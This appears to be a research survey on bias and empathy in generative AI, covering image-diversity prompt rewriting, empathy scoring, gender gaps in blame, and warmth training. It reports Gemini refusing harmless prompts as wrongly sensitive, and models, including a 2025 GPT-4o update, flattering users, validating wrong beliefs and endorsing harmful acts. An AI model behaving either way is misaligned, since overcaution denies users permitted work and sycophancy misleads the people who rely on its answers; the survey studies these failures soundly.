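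OpenAI found that users were 12 times as likely as before to say that generated images included people of diverse backgrounds. Without a starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent. The figure also measures users' impressions, not how many people from each group appeared.

The post says only that OpenAI applied the technique "at the system level". In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) tested the successor, DALL·E 3, and saw that OpenAI was changing their prompts behind the scenes. DALL·E 3 drew more women than men overall, and only women in their example for "a data scientist". They suggest that the prompt changes caused this overcorrection.

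A hypothetical rule shows both the appeal and the danger of rewriting image requests. When a request mentions a person without giving race or gender, a program adds "man" or "woman" and one of four racial groups, choosing each option with equal probability. If the generator previously drew 95 percent of chief executives as men, it will now draw about half as women. That is more than the 31 percent of American chief executives who are women, but no single picture is false, since a chief executive can be of any race or gender.

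The prompt "A German soldier in 1943" also mentions a person without giving race or gender, so the program treats it the same way. Almost all German soldiers in 1943 were white men, but each picture now has only a one in eight chance of showing one. The chance that four pictures all show white men is (1/8)⁴, or 1 in 4,096.

Turning the rule off for every request that mentions a date would create the opposite error. Women and Black people made up a substantial part of Detroit's factory workforce in 1943, but without the rule the generator might show only white men. The generator needs difference awareness, which here means detecting when history determines who could have been present.

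### Gemini's historical pictures

Google made a similar mistake in February 2024, soon after it let users of its Gemini app create pictures of people. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that users were outraged by pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from creating pictures of people.

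The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Because Gemini had users all over the world, Google also wanted requests for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people. But a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should have produced what the user asked for.

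Raghavan said that Google's tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. These failures need different fixes. Better historical knowledge could correct the images of soldiers, but a user who asks for a white veterinarian has already specified the person's race, so the model only needs to follow the request.

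Google kept the feature off while it worked to improve it, and promised to test it extensively before turning it back on. Raghavan would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive pictures. In his explanation, he didn't specify whether "tuning" meant training the model, rewriting prompts or both, or how Google would identify requests that should not show a range of people. The episode became a standard example in the dispute over "woke AI", and that dispute later led to a United States order.

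By January 2026, Google's newer image model was generating images of people again, but Balestri found little of the diversity that Google had wanted in 2024. Balestri tested the model through Google's developer API, and the Gemini app may handle requests differently.

### The cost in historical accuracy

Historical errors extend beyond a few notorious pictures. For *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) compiled 756 cases, each recording the races or genders of a group of people who took part in a historical event. They used DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of each group, with and without an instruction to make the people diverse. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups, and the researchers scored how many of the seven each picture correctly included or left out. The table gives DALL·E 3's average scores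 for two wordings of the instruction.

| Request | Wording that asks for diverse racial groups | Wording that says people of any race can have the role |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Same, with step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

The instruction lowered accuracy by about 8 points, or an average of just over half an additional racial group wrong per picture. But when DALL·E 3 showed more racial groups after the instruction, about 36 percent of the pictures were no less accurate than before.

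Even without the instruction, DALL·E 3's pictures contained an average of 1.3 more racial groups than the record supported. OpenAI may have been rewriting those requests too, and labelling errors could also have added groups that were not there. Neither is likely to explain the whole drop in accuracy with the instruction, because the accuracy of Stable Diffusion, which the researchers ran themselves, also fell from 63.7 percent to 60.8 or 58.6 percent.

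To reduce the errors, Wan and colleagues had a language model read relevant Wikipedia passages about an event and add facts about the participants to the image request. Having a model reason without those facts worked less well, because it could correctly identify the participants as all men and still include women in its plan for the image. The Wikipedia method had an advantage in this test because the researchers also used Wikipedia, with the same search method, to decide which answers were correct. It may do worse on events that Wikipedia covers poorly.

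Commercial generators can now look up facts in a similar way. In its thinking mode, ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web and reason before generating an image, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). This should help with pictures of German soldiers, but the card does not report whether it makes historical pictures of people more accurate.

### Steering the model towards a target

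Developers can also steer the generator towards chosen proportions. In *Balancing Act* (2024), researchers trained a classifier to recognize gender from Stable Diffusion's internal activity, then used it to guide pictures towards an even gender split during generation. *Debias Anything* (2026) aims for the same split without changing the rest of the picture. In a demonstration with six firefighters, the method changed the gender of three but kept their clothing, pose and background.

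A correction for gender imbalance can stop working when a user changes the guidance scale. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had retrained at one guidance setting to balance gender. The share of women in its images varied by an average of 19.3 points across settings. Kim and colleagues' own method adjusts the unprompted starting point that guidance pushes away from, and it reduced the variation to 9.4 points. On FLUX.2, which nobody had retrained for balance, the method reduced the average imbalance at each occupation's worst setting from about 94–6 to 86–14, which is still far from equal.

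### Which standard for which request

None of these methods determines what the target should be, and an even split would be as wrong for German soldiers in 1943 as the random rewriting rule. Some requests have a fairly clear standard. If the user names a group, the picture should show that group. If the request concerns a real event, the picture should follow the historical record, including when the people involved were diverse. Requests like "a chief executive" or "a person" are harder because many different pictures would be accurate.

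Labour statistics are one possible standard for images of occupations, but someone has to match each prompt to an official category. Gupta and Brown had to decide whether "cleaner" meant janitors, 29 percent of whom are women in the United States, or housekeeping cleaners, 89 percent of whom are women. They used a weighted average of 46 percent. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) matches "astronaut" to aerospace engineers. American figures may also be a poor guide for a user in Nigeria. Under OpenAI's 2022 standard, the world's population, about half of the firefighters in generated images would be women, compared with 8 percent of real firefighters in the United States.

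The developer must also decide whether the proportions should hold for each user or only across all users. If 31 percent of the chief executives a model draws are women, about 23 percent of users who receive four independently generated pictures will see only men. To meet Google's aim of showing each user a range of people, the model would have to coordinate the pictures in a set.

Users can override a default by describing the person they want, and a tool like Nizam and Davis's also lets them choose the proportions. But many users will do neither, so the developer's default determines much of what people see. *GLEaN* (2026) helps the public see these defaults by blending more than 1,000 pictures from the same prompt into one face. Developers could publish the standard they use for each kind of request, along with the results. OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 report tests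 for harmful content, such as sexual and violent images, but not tests of who appears when the user doesn't specify.

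## How AI empathy is produced, rated and distributed

Chatbots also have a default tone. Someone who tells a chatbot that their father has died rarely says how much sympathy they want, so the model's training and instructions largely determine how much they get. This affects many people, since a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, according to a survey cited in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026).

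### How a model learns to sound caring

A base model learns from text in which people comfort one another, so it can continue a sad message with a kind one. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found signs of this training in models' replies. They defined ten tactics for expressing empathy, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating the feeling, giving advice and disclosing a similar experience. Annotators marked the tactics in 290 replies by people and 303 by three models, all answering the same 101 Reddit posts. The tactics people used most were also the ones models used most, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

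But the models used them much more uniformly. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the person's situation in every reply and validated their feelings in 90 percent. A typical reply might be: "I'm so sorry to hear that. It sounds as though your sister left you out, and anyone would feel hurt. You could tell her how you feel." This order (an expression of emotion, then paraphrase and validation, then advice) matched 88 to 92 percent of the models' replies and 61 percent of the people's. A longer version of the template matched 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies and accounted for most of the text in them. Gueorguieva and colleagues found the template partly by searching these same replies, which inflates these percentages. The longer version matched 60 to 83 percent of replies in a set of 2,962 from newer models.

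Empathic replies are therefore homogenized in much the same way as the nurse stories. A person who reads one reply may like it, and only a regular user would notice that the replies all have the same structure.

Post-training probably strengthens the habit. Readers in the same study rated the models' replies 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 for empathy on average, compared with 3.71 for replies written by people. If the raters who help to train a model have similar tastes, training can amplify their preference for caring replies, as it does other slight preferences. But Gueorguieva and colleagues tested only finished models, so they could not separate the effect of ratings from the effect of example answers.

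Developers can also design a chatbot's character. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes an exercise coach built around a clinical definition of empathy. The coach expressed more empathy overall than a chatbot that relied on the model's general idea of empathy. Without such guidance, a model may express less empathy. In one dermatology study, human clinicians used more empathic language than Google's Med-PaLM 2, and the researchers noted that the model had not been told to be empathic.

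### Scoring the words

The best-known scheme for scoring expressed empathy is EPITOME, which Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. They developed it with clinical psychologists for written conversations between people seeking support and strangers online. It has three parts, and a scorer rates each reply 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on each one. The weak examples below come from published research, and the strong ones are invented.

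| Part | What the scorer looks for | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine." | "I'm so sorry, and I'm worried about you." |
| Interpretation | Understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | "Being alone is difficult." | "It sounds as if your friends' silence makes you feel forgotten." |
| Exploration | Attempts to learn what the person has not said | "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" | "What happened when you tried to call your sister?" |

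Separate scores are useful because a reply can be warm without showing curiosity. Only 1 to 11 percent of replies from the first three models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested contained a question. Most would therefore probably score 0 for exploration, even though readers found the models' replies more empathic than the human ones.

### How well raters agree

The person who received a reply can rate it, or a third party can, such as a trained expert, an ordinary reader or a language model. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of rater on 200 conversations, using 21 questions from EPITOME and three other schemes. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

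Pairs of experts had a median kappa of 0.58. They agreed well about exploration (0.74 to 0.84), since a question is easy to spot, but poorly about interpretation, where the median was 0.29. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a median of 0.60 with the experts, while paid online workers without special training reached only 0.33. Gemini's score doesn't make it a better judge than an expert, because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts' ratings, which removes some of each expert's quirks and is therefore easier to match.

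Agreement with experts may also be the wrong goal for an AI judge. For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Agreement with those ratings was 0.33 for the online workers and 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the workers and the support-seekers may both have been generous raters, which would make them look more alike than they were. Even so, an AI judge that imitates experts could be a poor guide to whether a reply made the recipient feel understood.

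Asking raters to imagine the recipient doesn't solve the problem. Annotators for *EMPA* (2026) who tried to judge replies as if they were someone else, such as an elite climber or a person with a rare disease, disagreed substantially and often fell back on stereotypes. The paper notes that the same reply can comfort one person and seem patronizing to another.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that people agree more when they choose the more empathic of two replies to the same question than when they score replies individually. Six automated judges also matched people's rankings much better than an older judge did. The choice was easier in some pairs because one reply was written to be empathic and the other was written not to be. Even so, a ranking of two replies is more trustworthy than a standalone empathy score for a model, such as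 4.1.

### Comparisons with human writers

In the best-known comparison, a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT answered patients' questions that verified doctors had already answered on a Reddit forum. Health professionals who did not know the source of each answer rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathic, but only 4.6 percent of the doctors'. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer. The doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, so the result is weak evidence of how they treat their own patients.

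Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed this study and 14 others from 2023 and 2024. AI scored significantly higher in 13 of the 15, and human dermatologists did better in the other two. To combine studies with different rating scales, the researchers used the standardized mean difference:

d = (average AI rating − average human rating) / standard deviation of the ratings

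If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, d can be converted into the chance that a random AI reply outscores a random human one:

chance = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its middle. The thirteen studies with usable data gave a combined d of 0.87. Dividing by √2 gives 0.62, and about 73 percent of a bell curve lies below that point, so the AI reply would be rated higher than the human reply about three times in four. The next table applies the same conversion to some of the individual studies and to a broader meta-analysis by Ong and colleagues, which Gueorguieva and colleagues cite.

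| Comparison | d | Chance that the AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients' complaints | 2.08 | 93% |
| Doctors on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | 1.91 | 91% |
| Neurologists | 0.15 | 54% |
| Dermatologists | −0.99 | 24% |
| 13 health studies combined | 0.87 | 73% |
| 19 results combined (Ong and colleagues) | 0.54 | 65% |

The results differ so much between studies that the average is a poor prediction for any one clinic. The neurology study, the only one of the 15 to use a validated questionnaire for empathy, found the smallest advantage for AI. It covered only four common patient emails, though, so the questionnaire may not explain the smaller advantage. In all 15 studies, observers scored empathy, not the patients who had asked the questions. Only two studies involved clinicians who were replying to their own patients and had access to the patients' records.

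A later review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), combined four studies and found a d of 1.02. It covers some of the same research, including the 2023 Reddit study, so it adds little independent evidence.

Trained listeners are a harder test for AI than doctors, who write under time pressure and whose messages are often mainly about medicine. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one human reply and one from GPT-4. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten volunteers in the first two experiments, and from five crisis-line responders in Toronto in the last two.

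In the first experiment, the 54 participants gave GPT-4 an average of 4.08 out of 5 for compassion, compared with 3.50 for the volunteers. In the third, with 247 participants, the averages were 4.08 for GPT-4 and 3.47 for the crisis responders. Participants who did not know the sources preferred GPT-4's reply to the crisis responder's 74 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent in the health studies. GPT-4's lead was larger for accounts of suffering than for happy ones.

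This is good evidence about brief written replies but weaker evidence about crisis work. The experiment sampled only five responders, and they are trained for telephone conversations, where they can hear the caller's voice and ask follow-up questions.

Length explains some of AI's advantage. In one of the health studies, ChatGPT's full answers were rated as more empathic than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief answers were not clearly rated higher. Length cannot explain the whole advantage, because the people in the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote an average of 234 words and still scored lower than Llama, which wrote 147. Most of these comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are out of date as measures of current models.

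### Telling readers that an AI wrote it

Most of the health studies hid the source of each reply, but people who use a chatbot usually know what they are talking to. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the believed source of a reply matters, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Some were told that a person had written the reply.

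When the replies were labeled as human-written, participants rated them as more empathic and supportive and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held for short and long replies and for different models. It came mainly from replies that emphasized caring about the person and sharing their feelings, rather than understanding them. Participants who saw the human label but suspected that AI had helped with the reply gave it lower ratings.

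Labelling a reply as AI-written does not always cancel the advantage of its wording. In the third experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, accurate labels cut GPT-4's lead over the crisis responders from 0.83 to 0.38 points, and the share of choices favouring GPT-4 fell from 74 to 62 percent. The labels also identified the other reply as human, so the change may reflect both lower ratings for AI and higher ratings for people. Participants were judging replies to someone else, who might have felt differently about receiving comfort from a machine.

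A 2026 test by Festor and colleagues found a weaker label effect. They used 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up, half by people and half by GPT-4, and chose the ones that earlier readers had found most human. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no statistically significant effect. The second experiment, with 500 participants, repeated the label on every page. Advice labelled as AI then scored lower for overall quality (d = 0.26) and for seeming to share the friend's emotions (d = 0.21). The label had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to understand the friend or to want to help.

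Festor and colleagues' data fit a small label effect better than none, although they see the results as a challenge to the earlier findings. In the first experiment, the average rating was lower under the AI label than under the human one in all eight comparisons, and the researchers used a stricter significance threshold than most psychologists do. Nearly a third of the original participants could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author, which suggests many paid little attention to the label. The readers also judged advice meant for someone else, whereas Rubin and colleagues asked people about replies to their own troubles.

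This reluctance also appears in people's choices. *The AI Empathy Paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, reports 2026 experiments by Wenger and colleagues in which participants could choose to receive empathy from a person or from ChatGPT. They chose the person 57 to 62 percent of the time, a modest preference, even though they rated ChatGPT's replies higher.

### Unequal sympathy

A model that is empathic on average can still show some people less empathy than others. *Can AI Relate* (2024), an early study, tested whether models' replies to people seeking mental-health support depended on the race suggested by a post. Kumar and colleagues cite evidence that the level of empathic support varies between demographic groups.

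*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on gender. Its counterfactual audit, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 scenarios in which users describe something unreasonable they have done and ask whether it was justified. In one, a user who runs an urban apiary with a partner has diverted the money for winter sugar supplies to a stand and told the partner to trust the decision. Ten models answered two versions of each scenario, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten, also judged how much of each answer expressed empathy and whether it put all the blame on the user.

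In conflicts between partners, the models put all the blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women. They also devoted a smaller share of their answers to empathy for men, by about 9 percentage points on average. The share was 9.6 percent for men and 15.5 percent for women with GPT-5.4, and 13.6 and 30.8 percent with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. In public disputes, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work, the average gap in blame was about 6 points and the gap in empathy about 4.

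The gap in disputes between partners is harder to interpret because the female user has a boyfriend and the male user has a girlfriend, so both people's genders change. The models may be harsher on men, more protective of women who have been wronged, or both. In the public disputes, only the user's gender changes, so the smaller gap there is clearer evidence that the models treat men more harshly.

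*AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a later preprint that separated the two effects by changing each party's gender independently in 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum. When the person asking was a woman, the odds that a model would blame her fell by 9 to 52 percent. When the other party was a woman, the odds of blaming the person asking rose by a factor of 2.7 to 9.2. Most verdicts stayed the same, but the other party's gender had the larger effect, which probably explains much of the gap between partners in GAMA-Bench.

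The measurements seem sound. When Si and colleagues replaced the judge with GPT-5.4, the gaps went in the same direction in 97.5 percent of comparisons. Human reviewers agreed with the original judge on 76 to 83 percent of their comparisons, although they checked for punishing or soothing language, not for the share of empathy.

Some differences might be defended on the grounds that men's violence towards partners causes more serious injuries on average, so difference awareness might require a sterner answer to a man who had grabbed his girlfriend's arm. But this cannot explain the pattern of blame, because the gap in full blame was smallest for minor violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. It is also unclear whether women got the better answers. A woman who reads her boyfriend's messages may need to hear that she was wrong more than she needs an explanation of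 her insecurity.

Post-training may be part of the cause. Si and colleagues report that instruction-tuned versions of a small Qwen model often used harsher language towards men than the base version did, with no similar change towards women. Larger Qwen models had wider gaps, and letting models reason first did not reliably narrow them. The hiring audits found that most recent models also favoured women, so a developer who tests only for bias against women would miss both biases.

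People from different cultures may want different kinds of support. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) described the same emotional experiences to models but varied the user's age, gender and culture. In one example, the reply to a woman from a Confucian culture drew on that culture, while the reply to a man from an English-speaking country focused on solving the problem. Only the user could say whether such a difference is thoughtful adaptation or a stereotype.

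Raters' backgrounds may also affect empathy scores. In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), which tested support for people with post-traumatic stress disorder, non-white participants rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's empathy at 3.81 on average, compared with 3.53 among white participants. The difference was not statistically significant, but it illustrates a possible source of error, because a gap between groups can come from the raters as well as the answers.

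Equal sympathy for every feeling would also be a mistake. EPITOME rewards replies that show understanding of a feeling, whatever the feeling is about. If a user is furious that immigrants have moved in next door, a model could say that anyone would be angry and earn a high score while encouraging the user's hatred. A better reply might acknowledge that the user feels unsettled but reject the idea that the neighbours have done anything wrong. Tests of empathy need a separate check on what the reply endorses.

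### Whether empathy without feeling is hollow

Some researchers think no score could show that AI is empathic. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in 2022 that empathic AI faces obstacles in principle, because a machine cannot experience the emotions of the person it is talking to. The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked with Rubin on the label studies, has made a similar case. On this view, "I'm so sorry" is valuable because the speaker is sorry, and the same words from a chatbot are an imitation.

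A related objection is that AI empathy takes no effort. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that we can infer from a person's empathy how close they are to us and whether they will stand by us later. A friend who listens until 2 a.m. has given something up, which is a reason to expect help next week. A chatbot makes no such sacrifice, so its reply is no evidence of commitment. This would explain why people value identical words less when they are labeled as AI-written, especially words about sharing and caring. Perry also warns in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that if people come to assume AI wrote every kind message, sincere messages from other people may start to feel hollow too.

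Inzlicht and colleagues reply that empathy is an exchange between two parties, so the recipient can benefit whatever the other party feels. Human empathy is also scarce. Crisis workers get tired, and people tend to sympathize more with those close to them than with strangers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong says AI is "never tired" and "always patient." Someone alone at night may have nobody to talk to except a chatbot. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* goes further, proposing to define empathy by what it does for people in a relationship, without requiring the empathizer to feel anything.

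The evidence supports part of this reply. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an experiment in which recipients felt equally heard by AI and by people when responses from both were labeled accurately. Users of the exercise coach in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* benefited when it was more empathetic, even though they struggled to notice the difference. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a clinical trial in which an AI therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, but therapy involves much more than empathy, so the trial does not show which part helped. These findings do not address the argument about commitment. A chatbot can help someone through a bad night, but it cannot visit them in hospital, and a user who comes to depend on it may have fewer friends who would visit.

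The claim that AI's impartiality makes up for the bias in human sympathy is weaker. GAMA-Bench shows that models have preferences too, and a popular model applies the same preferences to millions of people.

Whether AI empathy is deceptive depends partly on its wording. A claim to have had a similar personal experience would be false, and none of the replies from the first three models that Gueorguieva and colleagues tested made one. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is harder to judge, because people also say it out of politeness. Telling users that they are talking to an AI removes one kind of deception, but they may still have the impression that it cares. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, readers who had been told that an AI wrote GPT-4's advice still gave it 4.13 out of 5 for seeming motivated to engage with empathy. To reduce the risk of deception, a developer could have the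 model show that it has understood, as in "That sounds frightening", and avoid claims about its own feelings, such as "My heart aches for you."

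## When a warmer manner costs accuracy and independence

A reply can acknowledge a feeling without accepting the belief that comes with it. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) give the example of a team lead who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline, suspects it was deliberate, and wants help writing a complaint. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and says that a missed deadline does not prove intent. A sycophantic reply agrees that the colleague acted deliberately, and a cold one corrects the draft without acknowledging the frustration.

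Training a model to sound kinder may also make it more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

### Training five models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this with Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations between users and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style. According to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to preserve every fact but add reassurance, use the informal style of a trusted friend and validate the user's feelings.

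The researchers then trained each model on the rewritten replies. They measured warmth by using an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how much more likely a text was after phrases such as "My friend said" than after ones such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the versions from that point. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

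The test had 500 questions each on general knowledge, popular misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 in general knowledge. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, published under the same title (2026), gives an example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, a warm model called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

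Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark that the user was feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were than the original models' in each case.

| What the message contained | Additional errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
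| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 percentage points. That range presumably describes particular models and conditions, since the averages are mostly near the bottom of it or below it. The paper also reports that errors rose by an average of 60 percent relative to each task's original error rate. For example, a model that goes from 10 wrong answers in 100 to 16 makes 60 percent more errors, which is an increase of 6 percentage points.

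### Whether warmth caused the errors

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several explanations for the errors other than warmth, because training a finished model on almost any new data can damage it. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

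The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the condition. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of comparisons. This suggests that the style of the replies mattered, though cold replies may differ from warm ones in more than warmth. The researchers also trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, which may have changed the original model less.

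*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* adds a control that the Nature study lacked, which is to train models on the original replies without changing their tone. It did this with three models of seven to eight billion parameters and a larger set of 15,870 conversations. Averaging its results across the three models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

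| Test | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Popular misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| General knowledge | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medicine | −5.0 | −5.3 |

The models lost about as much accuracy when they were trained on replies that had not been made warmer. The paper attributes the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, which consist mostly of single factual questions. For small models answering plain questions, this result is a serious objection to the claim that warmth caused the loss.

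The paper is weaker evidence against the finding about wrong beliefs. It used multiple-choice versions of the misconception and medical tests, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had models write free-text answers, which leave more room to soften a correction. On the paper's own sycophancy test, the small models gave the sycophantic answer more than 90 percent of the time before and after training, so warmth had little room to make them worse. The paper also did not compare the warm and original-tone versions on questions from sad users.

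Another experiment in the paper supports the concern about warmth. The researchers built a smaller training set that resembled the tests, and warm training on it reduced accuracy only slightly. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the honesty scores of all three models fell, from 50 to 27 percent, from 31 to 22 percent, and from 68 to 55 percent. Versions trained to use a tone suited to each task scored higher than the warm versions in every case. Together, the two studies are better evidence that uniform warmth makes models give in to pressure than that it makes them forget facts.

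### Why the two might go together

People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern from human text, where people who use caring words are often reluctant to contradict someone. Training a model to use more caring words could therefore make it more reluctant to contradict people. Human raters may make this worse during post-training if they prefer a warm answer to a correct one.

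*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for such a link inside models by estimating one direction in their internal activity for warmth and another for complying with harmful requests. If the two directions are similar, pushing a model towards warmth also pushes it towards compliance. They were similar in Llama 8B but much less so in the Mistral and Qwen models, so this explanation may not apply to every model. The paper's training method, based on less agreeable personas, made models safer while their measured warmth rose, which shows that warmth and compliance are separable. General knowledge scores fell modestly after this training.

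The Nature study cannot show how large the effect is in the newest commercial models. All five of its models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them. Developers also use many reward signals, some of which penalize false answers, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained only on rewritten examples. The researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated training might avoid the problem, and that users may rarely combine a sad disclosure, a wrong belief and a factual question in one message. Their results apply more directly to small companies that use similarly simple training to adapt an existing model into a companion or counsellor.

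### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, a large company with a more elaborate process, also released a model that agreed too readily. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

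During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

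In a hypothetical example, an honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80 percent of the reward and approval for the rest, the honest reply earns the higher reward, 0.82 to 0.74. If quality counts for 60 percent, the flattering reply does, 0.78 to 0.74. In that second case, training makes flattery more common even though quality still has more weight than approval.

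OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the user data over the testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call." The trial had a basic weakness, because users who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

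On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

The episode shows that approval ratings can favour sycophancy, but it does not isolate the effect of warmth, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects.

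### What flattering advice does to users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorse users' actions. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of statements about doing something harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

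The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot affirmed what half of them had done, but not what the others had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behaviour.

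In the other experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2.0 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read the non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read the sycophantic one.

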